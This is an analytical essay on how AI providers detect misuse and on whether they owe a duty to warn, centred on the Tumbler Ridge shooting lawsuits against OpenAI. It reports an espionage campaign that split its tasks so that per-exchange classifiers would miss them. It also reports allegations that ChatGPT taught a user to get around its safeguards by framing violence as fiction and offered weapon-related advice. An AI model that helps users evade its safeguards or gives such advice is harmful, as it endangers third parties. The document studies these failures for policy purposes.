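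Even so, Anthropic saw only part of the operation. It could not see what the attackers did with other companies' models, and it found signs that they had passed their access to other teams. Closing the Claude accounts ended Claude's part in the operation but did not remove anyone from a network they had already entered. The victims had to do that themselves, and they could do it only if they knew about the intrusion, so closing the accounts without warning them would have left some of the harm in place. The report also gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the attackers worked before Anthropic noticed.

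### From classifier to ban

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that score a user's requests and the model's replies for signs of particular harms. A high score may block a reply at once or flag the account for a closer look. Classifiers are fast and use little enough computing power to run on every exchange. But one that scores each exchange separately will miss harm that appears only when the exchanges are considered together, and the spies had designed their tasks with this in mind. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. A classifier for hacking will also flag many honest security professionals, who use the same tools as criminals and ask similar questions.

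Investigators then try to link accounts that belong to one person or group. They can compare payment details, internet addresses, working hours and the wording of requests. OpenAI (2025) says it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Investigators may miss links when people hide their location, and may wrongly link hundreds of students who share a university network. A criminal can also use somebody else's account. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Their requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer, and blocking the key would have cut off that customer as well as the criminals.

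A provider can also study how everyone uses a model without staff reading the conversations. Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for this, in December 2024. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters, and Claude gives each cluster a title and a summary. The system discards clusters that come from too few people, and analysts look at the rest.

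Clio can reveal misuse that nobody had thought to build a classifier for. In 2024 it led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. It also showed that existing classifiers were wrongly flagging Dungeons & Dragons players who asked about combat. However, the minimum cluster size hides every unusual user, including people with rare diseases and people planning to poison someone. Stricter privacy protection therefore makes such a system less useful for finding dangerous individuals.

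Monitoring eventually requires a person to read some of the conversations. Human reviewers can follow a long conversation and consider innocent explanations, and they can use AI to help, as Anthropic's investigators did in the espionage case. But they get tired, and they rarely know anything about a user's life outside the account, so they may be unable to tell whether someone is researching a novel or planning a murder. They also have nothing to read when the provider has agreed not to keep records of a business customer's requests.

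The last step is to refuse a request, restrict or close the account, or tell someone. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. If a banned user moves to a new account or another company's model, the provider may be unable to follow them. Banning accounts one by one, as Anthropic did during the ten days, stops each account from contributing sooner but may alert the rest of the group. After closing an account, the provider still has to decide whether to tell anyone else. OpenAI faced that question with a ChatGPT account it flagged in June 2025, months before the account's user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

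### Progress reports from Russian operatives

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, shows how much investigators can learn from requests that aren't harmful in themselves. It describes two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russians ran what looked like a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

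The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that they mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with its models. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's updates provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

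OpenAI had described a similar case in a report that February, in which ChatGPT refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a much wider set of operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other accounts that had ChatGPT polish work reports, which revealed the precautions the operators were taking. Editing a progress report seems harmless, so a classifier for propaganda would have little reason to flag it. Investigators find such reports by reading widely in accounts they already suspect.

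The conversations that developers read may contain false claims. OpenAI warned that the Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. In one report, the operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake email from an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI could compare that claim with matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. A claim about something that happened in private would have been much harder to check.

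The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve articles and write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 of their articles in about a dozen outlets. Each editor dealt with what seemed to be a freelance writer, but OpenAI could see that one cluster of accounts was behind all seven names. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT for that whole period.

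Both groups reached ChatGPT through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, so OpenAI's ban on access from Russia hadn't kept the Russians out. A provider may also see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that such groups may use different companies' models for different parts of their work.

These reports are evidence that monitoring can find serious misuse, but they cover only cases that were detected. Anthropic describes its own cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical ones. The reports don't show how many campaigns went unnoticed or how many harmless accounts investigators examined.

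### A billion users and a thousand dangerous ones

A hypothetical example shows why the number of harmless accounts matters so much. Suppose a provider has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, and its detector catches 90% of dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. The detector will flag 900 dangerous users and miss 100, but it will also flag about a million harmless users.

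The probability that a flagged user is dangerous is therefore:

(0.9 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0009

Roughly one flag in 1,100, or 0.09%, is correct. The detector is quite good by ordinary standards, but dangerous users are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones. To make half of the flags correct, the provider would have to cut its false positive rate to less than one in a million.

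Alternatively, it could have people check the flags. Suppose each round of review upholds the flags on 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless users who reach it.

| Stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automated detector | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| First human review | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Second human review | 729 | about 100 | 88% |

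Review makes an enormous difference, but at ten minutes per case, the first round would take about 167,000 hours, which is more than 90 people working full time for a year. A company with a billion users can afford that. The more serious drawback is that strangers read the conversations of a million harmless people. Each round also misses some of the dangerous users, and by the end the provider has missed 271 of the original 1,000.

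The table is also optimistic, because it assumes that the mistakes at each stage are independent. A violent short story that the detector wrongly flags may well mislead both reviewers, since they all read the same words. A later stage helps most when it adds new information, such as the account's history. If the provider ran its detector every month and the errors fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag about 12 million people in a year.

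Narrowing the search can help more than hiring reviewers. Suppose the provider ran the same detector only on 100,000 accounts that were using automated agents to probe other organizations' networks, and 100 of those accounts belonged to attackers. It would flag 90 attackers and about 100 harmless users, so almost half of its flags would be correct before any human review. The espionage campaign was closer to this second example, because few accounts have Claude send several requests per second in an operation against 30 organizations, while many people say alarming things to a chatbot.

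### The privacy objection

Monitoring affects more people than the million in the example, because anyone who thinks a stranger may read a conversation may decide not to have it. A new mother with frightening thoughts about harming her baby might keep quiet, as might a teenager with questions about sex or a researcher trying to understand terrorist propaganda. Some of them would lose useful help. The provider might also lose information about the people it most wants to find, because they have the most reason to go elsewhere.

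People now confide in chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts. Yet nearly half said they had discussed their health with a chatbot, and more than a third their finances. This may be because worries about privacy don't change behaviour much, or because people assume that nobody is reading. We can't tell from these figures what they would do if they expected a reader.

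In September 2026, many ChatGPT users learned that people might be reading their conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors were reading real conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The contractors were rating the chatbot's replies so that OpenAI could improve its models, not looking for misuse. They didn't see usernames, but Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that they could see a summary of the user's "memories", which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but warns in its documentation that the filter can miss some.

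Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that month. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were and that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

OpenAI had already responded to privacy claims in a different case. In May 2026, a San Diego woman sued the company, alleging that it sent users' queries to Meta and Google through tracking code in ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). In August, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that she had consented to its terms of use and privacy policy, which stated that the company might disclose users' prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

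A court may accept that as a legal defence, but it is a poor answer to the moral objection. Few people read such terms, and a user can't consent on behalf of the friend or patient whose troubles they describe. Consent also doesn't prevent the chilling effect, because users who understand that a stranger may read the conversation are the most likely to hold back. European law requires more of the company. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an organization must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them.

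Records can also reach people the provider never meant to have them. In a July 2025 interview described in Serena Smith's *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that a lawsuit could force the company to produce users' most sensitive conversations, which he called "very screwed up". Governments could also misuse monitoring, since a system built to catch terrorists would need few technical changes to catch dissidents. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, support more monitoring of AI after release, but they warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian.

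One of several replies from defenders of monitoring is that developers can rely on aggregate analysis such as Clio's, which exposes much less of users' conversations. This works well for learning about common problems, such as a model that gives bad medical advice, but poorly for finding a single user who plans to kill someone.

Another option is to delete records quickly. Thieves can't steal a conversation that no longer exists, and courts can't order a company to hand it over. But investigators need some history to link accounts or recognize a campaign that lasts for weeks. A sensible compromise would be to delete most conversations soon and keep flagged ones longer, although people flagged by mistake would then lose the most privacy.

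A provider could also limit monitoring to a few serious harms or to certain kinds of use. Stein and Dunlop mention arguments for restricting it to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would leave ordinary conversations unmonitored and focus on uses where errors are likely to be fewer. A rule applying to all agents, whoever ran them, would have covered the espionage campaign but missed the Russian progress reports. It would also miss anyone who tells a chatbot about a plan to hurt somebody.

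Finally, a provider can hide a user's identity from reviewers until they decide that the case is serious. It can't remove the identity altogether, as it could when contractors only rate replies, because it has to know whose account to close. But most harmless users would at least remain anonymous to the reviewers.

None of these measures removes the objection, but together they could weaken it considerably. In the invented example, only software would examine the conversations of 99.9% of harmless users. Many people already tolerate that from their email provider's spam filter. They would have more reason to object if the same scan could lead to a police visit.

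### What a provider could reasonably have to do

Error rates like these make it unfair to require a provider to find every dangerous user. Even the good detector in the example misses one in ten, and careful review misses more. Failing to catch someone is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. A court would learn more by asking what the provider was looking for and what it did with the flags.

A reasonable duty would begin with automated checks for a short list of grave harms, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons that could kill many people, and credible threats to life. It would require closer monitoring of agents than of conversations, because stopping an agent may stop the harm itself, and an agent's pattern of activity is often better evidence than a remark in a chat. The provider would also have to follow up specific warning signs. For example, if several accounts appear to be attacking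 the same hospital, the provider shouldn't be able to excuse itself by saying that each request looked normal.

How sure the provider needs to be should depend on what it plans to do. An automated flag can justify declining one request or showing the user a helpline, because a mistake does little harm and the user can carry on. A person should normally review the case before the provider closes an account, and the user should be able to appeal. In the example, passing a name to the police on an automated flag alone would be indefensible, since the provider would report more than 1,000 harmless people for every dangerous one. Even after the first human review, about 12 of every 13 reports would be mistaken. A provider should not routinely report people on such evidence, though some emergencies may justify it, if the threat is specific and imminent and a call might save a life.

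The duty to monitor should also cover testing. A provider can estimate how much misuse its detectors miss by having staff imitate attackers, and how often the detectors flag harmless use by checking a random sample of flags. Anthropic already accepts a "responsibility to disclose" misuse of its services. If providers also disclosed their test results, a regulator could compare the misuse they stop with the number of innocent people whose conversations they read in the process.

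## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the duty to warn

In June 2025 OpenAI closed a ChatGPT user's account but decided not to report the user to the police. Eight months later the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Victims' families are now suing OpenAI for not making a report. OpenAI's software had found the account and its staff had reviewed it, so the company did not fail to monitor this user. The case is mostly about what a provider owes other people after it has reviewed an account.

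### From the flag to the apology

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, admitted the main events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the case called for a referral, meaning a report to the police on the company's own initiative. OpenAI banned the account but decided against a referral.

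After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed it. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she shot dead five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that around two dozen people were injured. One of them, 12-year-old Maya Gebala, survived gunshot wounds to her head and neck.

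The public learned of the ban from *The Wall Street Journal*, and OpenAI then confirmed it. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, the account had discussed scenarios involving gun violence, and some of OpenAI's safety staff had urged the company to alert the authorities. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

In a letter dated April 23, Altman told the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. Gebala's mother, Cia Edmonds, rejected the apology and said it raised more questions than it answered. Apologizing did not concede a legal duty, because people often regret not doing things the law doesn't require. By November, OpenAI was arguing in court that the law had not required it to alert the police.

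### Credible and imminent planning

O'Leary attributes the June 2025 decision to the threshold OpenAI used then. The company referred a case to the police if it found "credible and imminent planning" of violence, and it hadn't found any based on what it could see at the time.

A threat is credible if the person means it and imminent if they will act soon. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who knew it would happen could truthfully have said in June that it was not imminent. The staff may have applied the rule correctly and still reached a terrible result. An imminence requirement makes sense for deciding whether to call an ambulance or a patrol car tonight. It makes less sense when someone is preparing slowly, because the police or a mental health team would have more time to help. Threat assessment specialists told Mother Jones about other high-risk cases involving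 chatbots in which someone intervened before any violence.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary says they now cover users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She writes that OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

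It is hard to tell how much looser the new standard is. O'Leary still describes the threshold for reporting as an imminent and credible risk, and OpenAI used nearly the same words in a blog post that April. The change seems to be in the evidence a reviewer needs, which used to be signs of a plan and can now be signs of danger. It is unclear how many more people the company will report as a result. O'Leary promises "transparency" about reports to the police. A yearly count of referrals would be a good start, especially if the police added how many turned out to be baseless.

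OpenAI also appears to have been revising its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote her letter little more than two weeks after the shooting, and in it she says the company had brought in the experts "several months" earlier. If so, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violence to see whether any met the new standard. The letter doesn't make clear whether anyone did this. It would have been a modest job compared with searching everyone's conversations, since staff had already reviewed these cases and found them troubling. A provider that lowers its threshold should look again at the cases that fell just short of the old one.

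### Who made the decision

The plaintiffs claim that two of the staff who looked at the account thought the threat of serious violence was credible and advised OpenAI to alert Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overrode the recommendation, and that Altman ratified the decision. The complaint that Bond quotes makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when their client thinks something is true but can't yet prove it. Lehane is not a defendant.

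Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no role. In his statement, he did not say who made the decision or whether some reviewers wanted to call the police.

If the plaintiffs are right about Lehane, a jury could easily find the company careless, because a press officer's worries have nothing to do with whether a teenager is dangerous. But the investigators may instead have disagreed with a lawyer who was applying the written threshold in good faith, which would be much less damning. A company that reported every user whom any reviewer found alarming would make many more reports. If courts treated every overruled recommendation as proof of negligence, companies would soon teach their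 reviewers not to write recommendations down.

Still, a provider could avoid the suspicion by keeping referral decisions away from anyone responsible for its reputation. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, doubts that internal arrangements are enough. He told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them, and argues that the law should require companies to report violent threats.

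### Tarasoff and special relationships

American courts start from the rule that nobody has a legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. If a café customer overhears two men planning a murder and does nothing, the victim's family can't sue her. One reason for the rule is respect for individual liberty. Another is that if forty customers overheard the plan, there is no obvious way to choose which one to sue.

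The rule has an exception for special relationships. A school has to protect its pupils, and a hotel its guests, because they depend on it for their safety. The relationship can also be with the dangerous person, as when a prison holds a violent inmate. No one has pointed to any dealings between OpenAI and the children of Tumbler Ridge, so the plaintiffs rely on OpenAI's relationship with Van Rootselaar.

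Their main precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapists that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that the therapists decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police. Officers found him rational and let him go after making him promise to stay away from Tarasoff. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

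The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the reasonably identifiable victims. California later wrote the duty into a statute, which lets therapists meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states with a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit therapists to disclose threats, and four with neither.

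The therapists in *Tarasoff* called the police, as the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done, but this didn't prevent the killing. This matters for the lawsuits because the plaintiffs have to show both that OpenAI should have made a report and that a report would probably have prevented the shooting. In the eight months before the shooting, officers might have found weapons or persuaded a relative to get help. But the teenager might also have told them politely that she was writing a story, and they might have taken no further action.

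### The therapist argument

Edmonds sued first, in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March 2026. She claimed that ChatGPT had equipped the shooter, according to *Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (Patriquin, 2026). In April the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, accusing them of aiding and abetting the attack, among other things. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported that thirty people who had been at the school followed in September, bringing the total to 37. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November there were 41 suits in California, and the plaintiffs included the provincial government and the local school district.

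OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's view that the shooting involved British Columbian policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under the province's wrongful death rules some families could recover little more than funeral costs. The location could also matter for the duty to warn, since *Tarasoff* is a California precedent and would not bind a Canadian judge.

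Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October filing that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar, so OpenAI had a responsibility like a therapist's. Gebala's lawyers accuse the company of practising psychology without a licence. They quote Altman, who said on a podcast in July 2025 that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as a therapist.

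OpenAI replied on November 18 that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists under California law. This is a good answer to a claim based on the statute, which is about psychotherapists, but a weaker one to a claim based on *Tarasoff* itself, because the court derived the duty from the relationship between therapist and patient before any statute existed. It would also be odd if a company could offer something close to therapy and avoid a therapist's duties because it had never applied for a licence.

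The relationship is the harder problem for the plaintiffs. A therapist knows the patient, has training in judging danger (though Lior points out that even therapists predict violence badly) and can change the treatment or try to have the patient confined. OpenAI's reviewers had only a set of conversations. The chatbot may have talked to Van Rootselaar for hours, but no one at the company was talking to her. The fact that other people confide in ChatGPT doesn't show that she did, although the logs of her conversations might.

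Lior thinks one part of the analogy favours the plaintiffs. Therapists owe their patients strict confidentiality, and *Tarasoff* forced them to break it. AI companies owe their users much less, so she argues that a duty to warn would conflict with fewer of their other obligations. But users haven't chosen those weak protections. Someone who tells a chatbot about an affair or a relapse may expect as much discretion as a clinic would give, and the law's failure to require it is a poor reason to reduce their privacy further. A therapist also sees perhaps a few dozen patients, each of whom knows who is listening, whereas an AI company has vastly more users.

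Courts have also disagreed about how identifiable a victim must be. Some states require only that violence was foreseeable, while others require a closer link between the danger and a particular person. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned a school or a classmate in June 2025, OpenAI could have warned only the police.

A less publicized case does not raise that difficulty. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman is suing over a ChatGPT user who she says was stalking her. Her law firm, Edelson PC, also represents Tumbler Ridge victims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. The company allegedly called it "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action, having earlier deactivated the man's account and then restored it. Police later arrested him, and he faced charges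 that included communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

The first claim in Doe's complaint is negligent entrustment, the same claim that can make someone liable for lending a car to a drunk friend. If her allegations are true, the person in danger had written to OpenAI to say so, and the company didn't need to search anyone's conversations or guess who was at risk. A court could find a duty on those facts without comparing ChatGPT to a therapist.

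The lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are weaker on this point. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned. The company has said it identified his account shortly after the attack and gave the information to the police. Chat logs that Mother Jones obtained show ChatGPT giving him tactical advice just before he opened fire. That would be a serious failure of the model, but not a failure to pass on something people at the company knew.

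### Monitoring as a promise

The plaintiffs might have a stronger argument under a doctrine called voluntary undertaking, which doesn't require comparing OpenAI to a therapist. Under this doctrine, someone who had no duty to help but starts helping must do it with reasonable care. For example, a hotel may have no duty to hire a lifeguard, but if it hires one who falls asleep on duty, it may be liable to a family who let their children swim because they saw the lifeguard's chair. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI chose to look for violent users and to decide which of them to report, and so took on a duty to decide carefully.

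Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which many courts follow, a victim in this position must prove more than carelessness. The victim must also show that the defendant's carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or that the harm happened because somebody relied on the defendant's help. The family at the hotel can show the last of these, because they relied on the lifeguard. It is much harder to show that anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI, since few people outside the company can have known how it handled such cases.

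Anyone claiming that OpenAI increased the danger would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if it had never monitored Van Rootselaar's account. In that case, she would have kept her first account. Gebala's lawyers say an OpenAI help page told people with deactivated accounts how to register again immediately with another email address. That makes the ban look weak, but it still left the victims no worse off than they would have been without it. Perhaps the police would have learned of the danger from someone else if OpenAI's staff had not appeared to be dealing with it, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

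The scope of the promise is another obstacle. Courts generally hold defendants only to what they undertook to do. OpenAI could argue that it undertook to report only credible and imminent planning, and that it kept its promise if a careful reviewer found none.

A duty that falls only on firms that monitor would also reward those that don't. Lior recognizes this danger but expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the risks are well known. She would begin with a narrow duty, limited to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. She regards Tumbler Ridge as a relatively straightforward case because people reviewed the account after it was flagged. Her other example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father whose son killed himself alleges that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. A narrow duty like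 Lior's would be fairer if a separate rule required large providers to run flagging systems.

### The free speech defence

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Character Technologies made a similar argument in the *Garcia* case. The Daily Journal quotes its lawyers' comparison with Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and with earlier suits over films and games. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organization FIRE, criticizes the judge for giving the question only a cursory analysis before declining to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The criticism is partly fair, because people use chatbots to receive ideas, and a judge who thinks the Constitution doesn't protect the words they read should explain why.

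Constitutional protection for words doesn't extend to every use of them. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against a publisher after a murderer followed its manual for contract killers. But the publisher had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

In any event, the defence covers only the claims that ChatGPT's replies fed Van Rootselaar's fixation on violence, because those claims are about what the chatbot wrote. It does not cover the failure to call the police. Suppose she had typed the same things into a diary app that never replied, and the app's staff had read them. The argument for warning somebody would be almost unchanged, and there would be no chatbot output to protect. OpenAI could object that a duty to report would force it to speak, but American law already requires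 teachers to report suspected child abuse and doctors to report gunshot wounds.

### The order to release the logs

Much of the argument depends on the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which few people have read. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep them sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused, finding that the defendants had not shown compelling reasons to override the public's usual access to court records. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered the release for December 8. She exempted material on weapons and explosives and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a narrow proposal for filing it under seal.

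OpenAI had relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law and on the police investigation there. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. The plaintiffs had wanted possible sexual content involving a minor redacted, but Corley also refused to redact it because the cases are centrally about how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health.

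Her finding on the Stored Communications Act could matter well beyond this case. The 1986 act restricts when certain providers may disclose the contents of users' communications, and Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that it applies to ChatGPT. The act lets providers report emergencies only if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure "without delay". A company that thinks the act covers it therefore has a legal reason to wait until a threat looks imminent. If other judges agree with Corley, that reason largely goes away. But she was deciding whether to unseal documents, and another court could reach a different conclusion after fuller argument. As of December 5, she had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss the lawsuits.

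Some of the conversations have already leaked. According to the Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction or hypothetical cases. In November, citing unnamed sources, the magazine reported that the chatbot had called a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made "super cute" and later suggested improvements to it.

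Anyone with the logs should be able to check whether these reports are accurate and what the reviewers could have seen in June. But anyone who reads them now knows about the shooting, so remarks that were ambiguous at the time will look like obvious warnings. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with a few hundred others that OpenAI flagged for violence but did not refer, remove the names, and ask experienced threat assessors which users they would report. OpenAI's decision would look careless if most of them picked Van Rootselaar and few others, but much easier to forgive if they picked her along with half of the other users.

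### Knowledge, control and the chatbot's part

The moral question is easier to think about with a simpler case. A bus driver hears a passenger describe in detail how he is going to shoot people at a school, and he seems to mean it. She didn't give him the idea, and her only control over him is that she can make him get off the bus. Most people would say she should still call the police, since the call would take a few minutes and could save many lives. So knowing about a threat can give someone a moral duty to warn, even if she has almost no control over the person making it and did nothing to contribute to it.

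Control over an account doesn't by itself support a duty to warn in the way that knowledge about the user does. OpenAI could have closed Van Rootselaar's account at any time, as it could anyone's, but it had no reason to until it learned something about her. After that, it could control her account but not what she did elsewhere. The ban may have made a warning more important, because OpenAI was losing its best means of observing someone who had worried its staff. Leaving the account open to watch her would have been worse, since the company would have kept supplying the chatbot to a person it thought might be dangerous.

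If the driver had spent an hour egging the passenger on, she would owe his intended victims a good deal more, and she should act on weaker evidence and accept a greater sacrifice to herself. The same goes for OpenAI if ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or gave her useful advice, which is a serious possibility. Encouragement before the ban in June would strengthen the duty to warn at that time. Any encouragement on the second account would have come too late to affect that duty, but it would support the claims about ChatGPT's design and make the failure to catch a returning user more serious.

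The duty therefore seems to start with knowledge, and the chatbot's contribution affects how demanding the duty is. An automated flag is too unreliable to count as knowledge that someone is dangerous, but it is a reason to have a person review the conversations. Once trained staff have read them and judged the threat credible, OpenAI is in much the same position as the driver. The plaintiffs say this happened. If they can prove it, OpenAI had a moral duty to call the police in June 2025, whatever the courts decide about its legal duty.

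The comparison slightly favors the critics' case. The driver can see the passenger's face, and she may hear only one such speech in her whole career. OpenAI's staff see only text, and a great deal of it comes from people who are joking, writing novels or going through a terrible week. The staff have to be willing to respond the same way to everyone who writes similar things.

### People reported by mistake

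Dangerous users are so rare that most of the people a detector flags will be harmless, and human review only partly corrects this. Loosening the reporting threshold makes the problem worse because the added reports come from the most doubtful cases. If 10% of the reports under the old threshold were right, the proportion among the added ones will probably be lower.

A warning also has to prevent an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI refers 1,000 cases to the police, that five involve people who would otherwise kill, and that a visit stops one in five of those. The policy prevents one attack and sends officers to 995 people who would not have hurt anyone. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on how the visits go. If each is a short talk with an officer experienced with people in distress, many of us would accept them to prevent another Tumbler Ridge. If one in a hundred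 ends with someone forced into hospital or facing drawn guns, the policy does serious harm to about ten harmless people.

Reporting a user to the police can also cause less visible harms. A police record can come up in a job application or an immigration hearing, and a police visit can reveal to a teenager's parents something the teenager had told only a chatbot. In some countries, the police may also be more dangerous than the user being reported.

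These errors do happen. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to give his account back. Part of the remedy would take little effort. A company that reports a user should find out how the case ended, and restore the account if the report was wrong and it has no other reason to keep it closed.

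OpenAI also faces pressure to protect users' privacy. Law360 reports that users are suing it for letting strangers read their chats. A company under both kinds of pressure may adopt whatever policy its lawyers find easiest to defend. That could mean reporting far too many people or hardly monitoring chats, and neither would do much to prevent another shooting.

A better threshold would still require that the threat be credible, but no longer that violence be imminent, and it would leave the judgement of credibility to trained people. The report should go to a unit that can assess it before anyone visits the user. It should include the conversations that caused the concern, not the user's whole history, and state what the company doesn't know, such as whether the user owns a gun. O'Leary's promise of a direct contact with Canadian police could help with this. For less serious cases, a provider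 can direct the user to a local crisis service, which OpenAI has said it will do more often. The police decide what a referral leads to, and a company can't write rules for them or for its competitors, which is one reason Canadian legislators have taken up the matter in Bill C-34.

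## Reporting laws in the United States and Canada

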